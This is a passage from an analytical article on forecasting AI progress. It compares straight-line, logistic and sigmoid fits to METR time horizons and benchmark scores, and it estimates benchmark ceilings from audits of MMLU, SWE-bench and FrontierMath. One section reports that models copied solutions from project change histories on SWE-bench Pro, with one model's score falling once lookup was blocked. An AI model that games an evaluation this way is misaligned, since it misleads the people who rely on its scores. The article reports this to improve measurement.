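*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post critical of the measure, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. Those 14 tasks strongly influenced the paths of both the sigmoid and the exponential.

### The fitted ceiling and later horizons

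Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling of their sigmoid, but the date of its inflection point allows a rough estimate. METR's paper gives horizons of 39 minutes for o1, released on 5 December 2024, and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025. The logistic curve that passes through both points and has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 has a ceiling of about three hours. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted need not pass exactly through these points, so its ceiling could be somewhat higher or lower.

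Later models passed that level within months. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out a three-hour ceiling. But it predates the preprint by Ge and colleagues, which is dated 9 February 2026. A METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes Opus 4.5 as already having the longest measured horizon in mid-January. The same employee made forecasts for 2026 that January and found them much too conservative about a month later.

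METR reports a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, about four times the estimated ceiling. Measurement problems are serious but too small to explain that gap. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves to success against task length lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Correcting for errors in the human task times might lower them by about 30 percent, and METR cannot rule out a 60 percent reduction. Any one of these corrections would leave Opus 4.6 above three hours.

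Modis would not have been surprised by the low ceiling. Squared error in minutes gives more weight to recent models. He usually gets his highest ceilings by weighting recent data this way, but here the ceiling was still biased low.

The later horizons are evidence against this particular sigmoid, but they do not establish that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four trends in model ability to the same task results, and all four fitted about equally well. On average, models would reach one-month tasks in September 2028 with exponential growth in the horizon, and in November 2027 with a trend that accelerates further. With an S-shaped trend in ability, they would almost never reach them. The post warns that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

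Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who fits any curve to horizons could mistake this unevenness for a change in the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

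The two-part sigmoid model has held up better than the single sigmoid, mainly because its prediction was less immediate. It places the inflection point of base capability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, just before the two projections separate. Comparing them would require longer tasks, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

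### Why the bend should come now

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that this is no reason to think it will flatten just when someone happens to analyse it. He compares the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues with two other sets of forecasts. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Solar power forecasts repeatedly showed new installations levelling off, but they kept growing.

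Sandberg and colleagues found the same error in their simulation. Alexander chose his cases because they failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts go wrong, but the simulation suggests that logistic fits are prone to this error.

He thinks the best remedy is to understand the process behind the trend. Someone who knows how ramjets work can estimate a ramjet aircraft's top speed without fitting a curve to speed records. For AI, a forecaster would have to model factors such as data centre construction and the pace of better algorithms. He argues that anyone forecasting AI progress without modelling the process should start from Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019 and expects it to last roughly seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it lasts less than two more.

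That percentage comes from the formula t/(T + t), which gives the chance that a trend T years old will end within the next t years. Here it equals 2/9. The result depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Starting from 2017, the year he gives for GPT-1, would lower the chance to 18 percent. Sandberg and colleagues say that a closely related principle can be applied to the date of an inflection point when the starting date is known, but only with caution.

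Ge and colleagues think their curve bends because base models had largely stopped improving and reasoning took over as the source of growth. They prove that a product of several sigmoids, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one has passed its inflection point. Under this model, the plateau comes when no new technology arrives to take over. The timing depends on future inventions, and they say only knowledge of the field can settle it.

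They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They largely agree with METR on fragility, since METR also writes in its appendix that horizons with no sign of levelling off cannot show when a plateau will come. Their stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, held up poorly over the following months. The version for the ICML 2026 conference, *Position*, nevertheless replaces the original title's question with the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It keeps the stated aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

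Benchmark accuracy, unlike the time horizon, has a maximum of 100 percent. This matters for Alexander's argument because it gives us a reason to expect a bend within a known distance. The straight line through the four invented models in the opening example can continue for at most four more orders of magnitude, however long it has held so far.

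## When a straight line reaches 90 percent too early, and when too late

The direction of a forecasting error is easy to state backwards, so in this section a forecast is early if it puts a milestone at less compute than models turn out to need, and late if it puts the milestone at more. Finnveden expected straight lines to "overestimate how soon" models would pass 90 percent, meaning that the lines would give dates that were too early and underestimate the compute still needed.

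Whether a straight line reaches 90 percent too early or too late depends on the true curve. In the first case, accuracy follows a logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent.

### The tangent line and the curve

A forecaster knows the current accuracy p and how fast it is rising, and assumes that it will keep rising at that rate until it reaches the milestone q. This amounts to following the tangent to the curve at p. On the logistic curve the slope there is k·p(1 − p) per order of magnitude of compute, so the tangent line reaches q after

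(q − p) / (k·p(1 − p))

orders of magnitude. The curve itself climbs at a constant rate k on the logit scale, so it needs

(logit q − logit p) / k

Both distances are divided by k, so the steepness has no effect on which is shorter. Only p and q matter.

A logistic curve with steepness k has a slope of k/4 at 50 percent accuracy. A straight line that continues from that point at the same slope reaches 90 percent after 0.4/(k/4), or 1.6/k, while the curve reaches it after 2.2/k. The distances to 99 percent are 1.96/k for the line and 4.6/k for the curve. The logistic fit to the five invented models has a k of 0.64, so the line reaches 90 percent after 2.5 orders of magnitude and 99 percent after 3.1, while the curve takes 3.4 and 7.2.

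A straight line extended from 10 percent reaches 90 percent too late rather than too early. The curve's slope at 10 percent is only 0.09k, so the line takes 8.9/k to reach 90 percent, about twice as long as the curve. The table gives the distances in units of 1/k.

| Current accuracy | Line to 90% | Curve to 90% | Line to 95% | Curve to 95% | Line to 99% | Curve to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
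| 10% | 8.89 | 4.39 | 9.44 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 6.79 |
| 20% | 4.38 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 4.33 | 4.94 | 5.98 |
| 30% | 2.86 | 3.04 | 3.10 | 3.79 | 3.29 | 5.44 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 4.60 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 3.21 |

From 20 percent, the same line is late for 90 and 95 percent but early for 99.

### The break-even accuracies

For each milestone there is one starting accuracy at which the line and the curve arrive together. Setting the two distances equal gives

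(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) = logit q − logit p

No simple formula solves this equation for p, but a computer can solve it quickly. The last column converts p to a raw score on a four-option test, with the milestone normalised too.

| Milestone | Break-even accuracy | Raw score, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 51% |
| 90% | 27% | 45% |
| 95% | 22% | 42% |
| 99% | 16% | 37% |

A straight line that starts below the break-even accuracy of 27 percent reaches 90 percent too late, and one that starts above it reaches 90 percent too early. From 27 percent, the S-curve steepens until it reaches 50 percent and then flattens, but it stays steeper than the line until 73 percent, where p(1 − p) is back to its starting value. The gap between the curve and the line grows until that point, then shrinks until the two meet at 90 percent.

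A higher milestone includes more of the flat stretch at the top of the curve. For the curve and the line to reach it at the same time, the curve must first get further ahead, which happens only if the line starts with a gentler slope. A gentler slope means a lower starting accuracy, so the break-even accuracy falls as the milestone rises. When the starting accuracy is 50 percent or higher, the curve only flattens, so the line reaches every milestone too early.

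An S-curve does not necessarily forecast better than a straight line when scores are very low. Ho and colleagues think their own sigmoid model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the models tested on them are still on the flat bottom of the curve. A forecast based on that fit would also reach 90 percent too late.

### Lines through older scores

Forecasters usually fit a line to several past scores rather than draw a tangent, so the line's slope is an average of past slopes. While a logistic curve is still steepening, this average is lower than the current slope, so the fitted line reaches 90 percent later than the tangent would.

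On a logistic curve, scores of 10, 50 and 90 percent are equally spaced in compute, because their logits are −2.2, 0 and 2.2. They are also equally spaced in accuracy, so a line through the scores of 10 and 50 percent reaches 90 percent exactly when the curve does. The tangent at 50 percent would reach it too early by 0.6/k. If the older score is 20 percent, the newer one has to be 35 percent for the line to be on time. If the older score is above 27 percent, the line is early whatever the newer score is.

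For the four invented models that score 30 to 60 percent, the straight line reaches 90 percent 1.3 orders of magnitude before the logistic curve. For the five that score 8 to 52 percent, the line reaches 90 percent 0.4 orders of magnitude after the curve, even though the largest model is well above the break-even accuracy of 27 percent. Dropping the two lowest of those five scores would make the line steeper and the forecast date earlier, so it helps to check how far back a line's data go before calling it early or late.

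### The cost of halving the errors

Above 90 percent, the choice of curve affects the forecast more than almost anything else. On the logistic curve, going from 90 to 99 percent takes 2.4/k, longer than the 2.2/k it takes to go from 50 to 90. The straight line tangent to the curve at 50 percent goes from 90 to 99 in only 0.36/k and passes 100 percent almost immediately afterwards.

The difference is easier to see in the error rate, 1 − p. This table shows the distance along the horizontal axis needed to halve the error rate each time, again in units of 1/k, for the logistic curve and its tangent at 50 percent.

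| Error rate | Accuracy | Line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 60% to 80% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 20% to 10% | 80% to 90% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 5% | 90% to 95% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 95% to 97.5% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 97.5% to 98.75% | 0.05 | 0.71 |

On the line, every halving costs half as much as the one before. On the curve, the cost settles at ln 2/k, or 0.69/k.

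Redrawing the tangent as scores rise does not solve the problem. A tangent drawn at accuracy p reaches 100 percent after another 1/(kp) orders of magnitude, which is 1.11/k when accuracy is 90 percent and 1.01/k when it is 99 percent. A forecaster who updated the line after every new model would keep predicting a perfect score just over 1/k away, or 1.6 to 1.7 orders of magnitude if k is 0.64.

A constant cost per halving means that the error rate follows a power law. The logistic formula gives

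1 − p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − m)))

and near the top, where the exponential is much larger than 1, this is close to exp(−k(x − m)). Since x is the base-10 logarithm of compute C, the error rate is then proportional to C^(−k/2.303). In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden described the approach to the maximum in the same way, as a power law between the remaining error and model size, data or compute.

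Near 100 percent, the error rate on the Gompertz curve also falls as a power law in compute, with its own k. For the five invented models, k is 0.64 on the logistic fit and 0.34 on the Gompertz fit, so halving the errors takes about 12 times as much compute on the logistic fit and about 110 times as much on the Gompertz. This difference accounts for most of the gap between their forecasts for 99 percent.

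*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaling law for prediction loss to derive how much more compute it takes to halve a model's error rate. It extends the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, in which an answer of T tokens is right only if every token is right. If L is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, accuracy is exp(−LT), and when LT is small the error rate is roughly LT. Halving the error rate therefore means halving L. Because L falls as C^(−α), where C is compute, this takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times as much with the Chinchilla exponents.

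At that exponent, the full formula implies that going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 6.6 orders of magnitude more compute, or roughly 4 million times as much. The estimate is rough because tokens in an answer are not independent and the calculation holds training methods fixed. Still, it shows how much compute the last few points could take if scale were the only way to get them.

Experiments support the same formula. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that −ln p falls as a power law of training compute on twelve benchmarks, once accuracy on multiple-choice tests is normalised. The team at Apple fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a broken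 neural scaling law with one break. This is only limited support for the law near 99 percent, because the published errors imply that only one of the twelve tests, the science quiz SciQ, had scores above 90 percent. The team also does not explain why the law should hold.

Errors may also stop falling before they reach zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to the power law to represent error that no amount of compute removes. The constant shrinks as a model gets more attempts at each problem and is effectively zero by about 100 attempts. When the constant is above zero, each halving of the error rate takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If 3 percent of answers stay wrong at any scale, halving the error rate from 10 percent to 5 means cutting the removable part from 7 percent to 2, a factor of 3.5 instead of 2.

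How much the last few percentage points of accuracy matter depends on how the model is used. Fogelson and colleagues contrast an engineer who checks a coding agent's work at regular intervals with one who wants the agent to complete the longest possible task. The first gains little from further improvement once accuracy per interval is near 100 percent. For the second, errors accumulate. If every step must succeed and steps are independent, an agent that gets 90 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, and one that gets 99 percent right has an even chance of completing about 69. A straight-line forecast that wrongly puts 99 percent shortly after 90 would therefore be a much more serious mistake for the second engineer.

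### If the scores stay straight for longer

So far we have assumed that scores follow a logistic curve, so any difference between the two forecasts is an error in the straight line. But if scores keep rising linearly until they reach 80 or 90 percent, as Finnveden thought they might, a logistic curve fitted to earlier scores gives dates that are too late.

Suppose the four invented models keep gaining 10 points of accuracy per order of magnitude until they reach 80 or 90 percent, and their error rates then fall as a power law, with no sudden change of slope where the two curves meet. The table gives the further orders of magnitude needed in each case, next to the two original forecasts.

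| Milestone | Line forecast | Truth, straight to 90% | Truth, straight to 80% | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

If accuracy follows a straight line up to 90 percent, the line is the better forecast for all three milestones (90, 95 and 99 percent). Even for 99 percent, its forecast is only 1.4 orders of magnitude too early, while the logistic curve's is 4.7 orders of magnitude too late. If accuracy follows a straight line only up to 80 percent, the line is still closer for 90 percent, the two are about equally wrong for 95, and the logistic curve is closer for 99. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use a line for 90 percent and a logistic curve for 99 on the same benchmark.

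Real scores provide some support for the line. Ho and colleagues refitted their model of scores from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, replacing the sigmoid with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0 to 100 percent and stops there. The clipped line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the sigmoid 86.4 percent, though the sigmoid had the better AIC. Both typically missed a score by about 10 percentage points. A line and a sigmoid fitted to the same scores usually differ by less than that, so the comparison cannot show how scores change over the last few points. It also used estimated capability rather than compute as the horizontal axis. Still, the comparison gives no reason to assume that real scores begin to bend at 50 percent.

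### From compute to dates

For the four invented models, the line and the logistic curve reach 90 percent accuracy at compute levels 1.3 orders of magnitude apart. If compute grows by r orders of magnitude a year, a gap of g orders of magnitude corresponds to 12g/r months.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), the gap lasts 22 months. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). If training compute grew only that fast, the gap would last 39 months.

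The slower rate is worth considering because a developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if the developer takes a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. In the article's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and these rates continued, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. According to the article, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

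Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their duration has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, unless developers make up the difference with more chips, compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the gap would last 28 months.

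The gap between the two forecasts should be converted into months using the growth rate of compute between the two forecast dates, which may differ from today's rate. If the largest of the four models finished training now and compute grew fivefold a year, the line would reach 90 percent in 4.3 years and the logistic curve in 6.2, both well after 2027. A forecaster who expects fast growth until 2029 and slow growth afterwards should therefore convert the whole gap at the slow rate, which gives 39 months.

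These conversions leave out improvements in training methods. Including them, at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues take as their central estimate, shortens the gap to 11 months if compute grows fast and 13 months if it grows slowly. The assumed rate of compute growth then changes the gap by only two months, while leaving out better methods doubles it at the fast rate and triples it at the slow one.

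## Scores above 90 percent and the true ceiling of a benchmark

Most of the forecasts so far assumed that a perfect model would score 100 percent. It may score less on a real benchmark because the answer key contains errors, some questions have several defensible answers, or an automatic test rejects correct solutions.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a separate logistic curve to each question, with its own floor and ceiling and with a model's ability on the horizontal axis. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. It is near 1 for a sound question and can be near 0 when the key is wrong. The ceiling of the whole benchmark is then the average of d over all its questions. If a share e of the questions is faulty, and strong models still match the key on a share h of those, then

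ceiling = 1 − e(1 − h)

On a test with open answers, h is usually close to 0. On a four-option test, it is 0.25 if models guess at random on faulty questions.

### How a lower ceiling moves a milestone

A logistic curve with floor 0, ceiling c and steepness k reaches the milestone q at a distance of ln(q/(c − q))/k beyond its midpoint. The table varies only the ceiling, with the midpoint and steepness fixed, and gives distances in units of 1/k.

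| Ceiling | Distance to 80% | Distance to 90% | Distance to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| 97% | 1.55 | 2.55 | 3.86 |
| 95% | 1.67 | 2.89 | never |
| 92% | 1.90 | 3.81 | never |
| 90% | 2.08 | never | never |

Each time the gap between the milestone and the ceiling halves, the S-curve takes another 0.69/k orders of magnitude of compute to reach the milestone. Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 95 percent halves the gap for a 90 percent milestone. With k at 0.64, the value from the five invented models, reaching 90 percent then takes 1.1 more orders of magnitude of compute, or about 19 more months if compute grows fivefold a year. The straight line has no ceiling, so its forecast doesn't change, even when no model can reach the milestone.

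Forecasters can also define the milestone as 90 percent of the attainable score. With a ceiling of 95 percent, that is a raw score of 85.5 percent. The curve reaches it after 2.20/k, the same time as with a ceiling of 100 percent.

### What audits have found

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the test's 57 subjects. More than 9 percent of the sampled questions were faulty. After weighting the subjects by size, the researchers estimated that 6.5 percent of the whole test is faulty. In virology, 57 percent of the sampled questions were faulty, mostly because the answer key was wrong.

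MMLU's ceiling would be 93.5 percent if models were marked wrong on every faulty question, but they match the answer key on some of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60 percent on all virology questions and 91 percent on those without errors, which implies that it matched the key on more than a third of the faulty ones. If models did so at that rate in every subject, the ceiling would be about 96 percent.

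A later check found far fewer flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared 1,000 MMLU questions with the experts' labels, which covered 373 of them. The experts had marked only 9 of those 373 as flawed, or 2.4 percent. A different mix of subjects may explain part of the difference. The paper's automatic warning signs flagged only two to four of the nine, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would set the ceiling too high.

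Older benchmarks have similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. On three reading tests, including DROP, up to about 30 percent of the sampled questions were faulty, often because the answer key omitted acceptable answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score of 87.9 on DROP may therefore be close to the highest attainable.

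Programming benchmarks have a different weakness, because they grade a solution by running tests that can reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

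The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks that o3 did not pass consistently. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, which puts the ceiling at 83.6 percent. Any faults in the other 362 tasks do not lower the ceiling, because o3 passed those tasks consistently.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken.

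The largest correction was to FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of all problems. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of 300 and removed 5.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Faulty share of the benchmark | Ceiling if models fail every faulty question |
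|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 randomly chosen questions | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed tasks of 500 | at least 16.4% | 83.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 suspect tasks of 731 | about 30% | about 70% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | 300 problems | 43% | 57% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | 50 problems | 40% | 60% |

Some audits cannot be used to estimate a ceiling. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked 998 suspicious questions from cybersecurity benchmarks and found that 238 had the wrong key. The paper warns that this 23.8 percent is not the benchmarks' error rate, since the check covered only questions on which models' answers tended to differ from the key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) likewise corrects questions on which one system's confident answers were marked wrong, and it does not measure the overall error rate. Checking a random sample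 of questions would find errors more slowly but would give a usable estimate of the error rate.

### Scores above an audited ceiling

The SWE-bench Pro audit implies a ceiling of about 70 percent, because about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Models have scored well above that ceiling. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

Some of the faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Leaving those tasks out of their count of faults lowers it from 34.1 to 24.7 percent and raises the ceiling to about 75 percent. The same adjustment to the agents' count gives a ceiling of 77 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share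 at 15 to 24 percent, which implies a ceiling between 76 and 85 percent.

Models can also find the published answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to the vendor blog Hyrax (2026), a study by the coding-tool company Cursor found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the change history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The lower score is just under the adjusted ceilings of 75 and 77 percent, though it is a second-hand figure for one model.

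Answers learned in training have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 faulty ones, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 89.8 percent instead of 83.6 percent.

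On multiple-choice tests, agreement with wrong answer keys can reveal this kind of exposure. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) that agreed with the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. They could not tell whether it had seen the test data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags 45 percent of MMLU questions as contaminated, meaning they were probably available to models in training, and estimates that these are easier for models than the rest. Easier questions may be more common on the web, so this does not prove that memorisation raised the scores.

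Human agreement is also an unreliable ceiling. An NYU blog post proposed 74 percent, the rate at which experts agreed on answers, as the ceiling for the science test GPQA. The benchmark directory LabIndex lists scores of 93 to 94 percent on GPQA Diamond in June 2026, above the 81.3 percent that expert validators achieved on that subset. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8 percent of the questions may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the others would score 94 percent, so the leading models may already be at the ceiling.

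### A forecast for FrontierMath Tier 4

The original FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much a wrong ceiling can change a forecast. When Epoch announced it in July 2025, the best score was 3 of 48 private problems, or 6.25 percent, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of cooperating agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 23 of the 48, or 48 percent, by May 2026.

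These two scores are ten months apart. A straight line through them rises 4.2 points a month and reaches 90 percent in March 2027. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent rises 0.26 logits a month and reaches 90 percent in late January 2027. But if 40 percent of the problems are faulty and models cannot match the answer keys for those problems, no model will score 90 percent on this set.

Dividing both scores by 0.60 gives the share of the attainable score, which rises from 10 to 80 percent. The logistic curve then gains 0.35 logits a month. It has to rise another 2.20 − 1.38 = 0.82 logits to reach 90 percent of the attainable score, which it does in July 2026, about six months before the unadjusted date.

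| Scores used | Line reaches 90% | Logistic curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | March 2027 | late January 2027 |
| Divided by 0.60 | late June 2026 | July 2026 |

The adjusted forecasts came much closer to later results on the corrected problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on 12 June 2026. The adjusted line predicts about 88 percent for that date, and the adjusted logistic curve predicts about 86 percent. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 percent in a run by Epoch on 29 September. That score means it solved all 41 private problems in the corrected set. The adjusted logistic curve predicts about 95 percent for late September, and the adjusted line passes 100 percent in early August.

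This is an illustration in hindsight, not a real backtest, because Epoch published the error rate in June 2026 and a forecaster in May could not have used it. The systems also differ. The agents that scored 48 percent had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text they generated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19 percent. With 19 percent as the May score, the adjusted logistic curve would reach 90 percent in early 2028 instead of July 2026. The choice between a single model and a system of agents therefore matters more here than the ceiling.

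The problems also changed. Dividing by 0.60 assumes that the 23 solved problems were all sound and that the corrected problems are about as hard as the others. Epoch found that scores rose for all models while their rankings stayed similar, which is consistent with the first assumption but is a weaker test of the second. Comparisons between developers are also weakened because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

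### When an answer key looks like a limit of the models

Epoch found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), an analysis of Tiers 1–3, gives an error estimate at release of 7 percent and uses 10 percent as a cautious assumption. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The final figure for Tiers 1–3 was 43 percent. With the cautious 10 percent applied to Tier 4, the logistic curve would have reached 90 percent of the attainable score in late December 2026, more than five months later than with the audited rate.

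In the same analysis, Epoch ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and counted how many it had solved at least once. The share rose from 29 percent after one run to 46 percent after 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Including runs of many other models raised the share to 57 percent, or 165 of 290 problems. Epoch guessed that the share would level off below 70 percent with further runs, and that about 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

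The audit later left about 57 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, nearly the same share that models had already solved. The two groups may not contain the same problems, since models can still match the answer to a flawed problem. But the similar shares suggest that errors in the benchmark caused much of the apparent limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected version of Tiers 1–3.

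The opposite mistake is to assume that a plateau at 95 percent proves the ceiling is 95. Vendrow and colleagues found that developers tend to retire a benchmark when scores level off at around 90 to 95 percent and blame the remaining failures on bad questions. After removing or correcting the bad questions, the researchers found that on most of the benchmarks no leading model scored 100 percent. Several models wrongly answered a simple question about a leaking pen.

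### Rescaling before the fit

Epoch AI normalises benchmark scores before fitting its capabilities index, and where it knows a benchmark's error rate, it lowers the maximum score accordingly. It divides original FrontierMath scores by 0.57 for Tiers 1–3 and by 0.60 for Tier 4. When a model has results on both the original and corrected versions, Epoch uses only the corrected result. This improves on the fit in the paper by Ho and colleagues, where every sigmoid rises to 100 percent, although they noted that errors could make real scores level off sooner.

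Rescaling fails when a score exceeds the assumed maximum. On SWE-bench Pro, a score of 80.3 percent divided by a ceiling of 70 percent gives 115 percent, which has no logit. Capping the result at 100 would hide the problem. The forecaster has to find out why the score exceeds the ceiling. If the audit ruled out tasks that models can legitimately pass, the ceiling should rise, but if the models had seen the answers, the score should be left out of the fit.

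Scores that have not flattened contain little information about the ceiling, so a forecaster without an audit cannot rely on curve-fitting software to find it. Tier 4 has an intermediate result from October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems. The logistic curve through all three scores has a ceiling of about 120 percent, twice the audited ceiling. If GPT-5 Pro had solved 7 problems, the ceiling would have been about 63 percent. If it had solved 5, no logistic curve with a floor of 0 would have passed through the three scores.

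Estimating a separate ceiling for each question can be unstable even with data from 114 models. For one mislabelled question, Land and Bikel's fit gave a ceiling of either 0.73 or 0, depending on where the search started. To avoid this, they fitted each question twice, with the ceiling set to 1 and then to 0, and compared how well the two curves fit the models' answers. Of the 200 questions where the fit with a ceiling of 0 had the largest advantage, 95 percent were mislabelled, although another language model made most of the judgements about which labels were wrong.

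Checking the best model's failures by hand takes less work than a full audit and gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. If a model scores 92 percent and half of its failures come from errors in the benchmark, a model that also answered the other half correctly would score 96 percent. This estimate works only if the model reached its correct answers legitimately. The corrected Tier 4 no longer needs this check because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 percent on it, which means that the remaining answer keys do not hold the ceiling below 100.

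## How both curves have predicted model scores

A curve can fit old scores well and still predict new ones badly, so a fair test holds some scores back. Pimpale and colleagues ran such a test on sigmoid forecasts. They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on the same six benchmarks for every model, and split them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each forecasting method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process for the remaining groups. They measured error only on frontier models.

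### Six methods and 38 models

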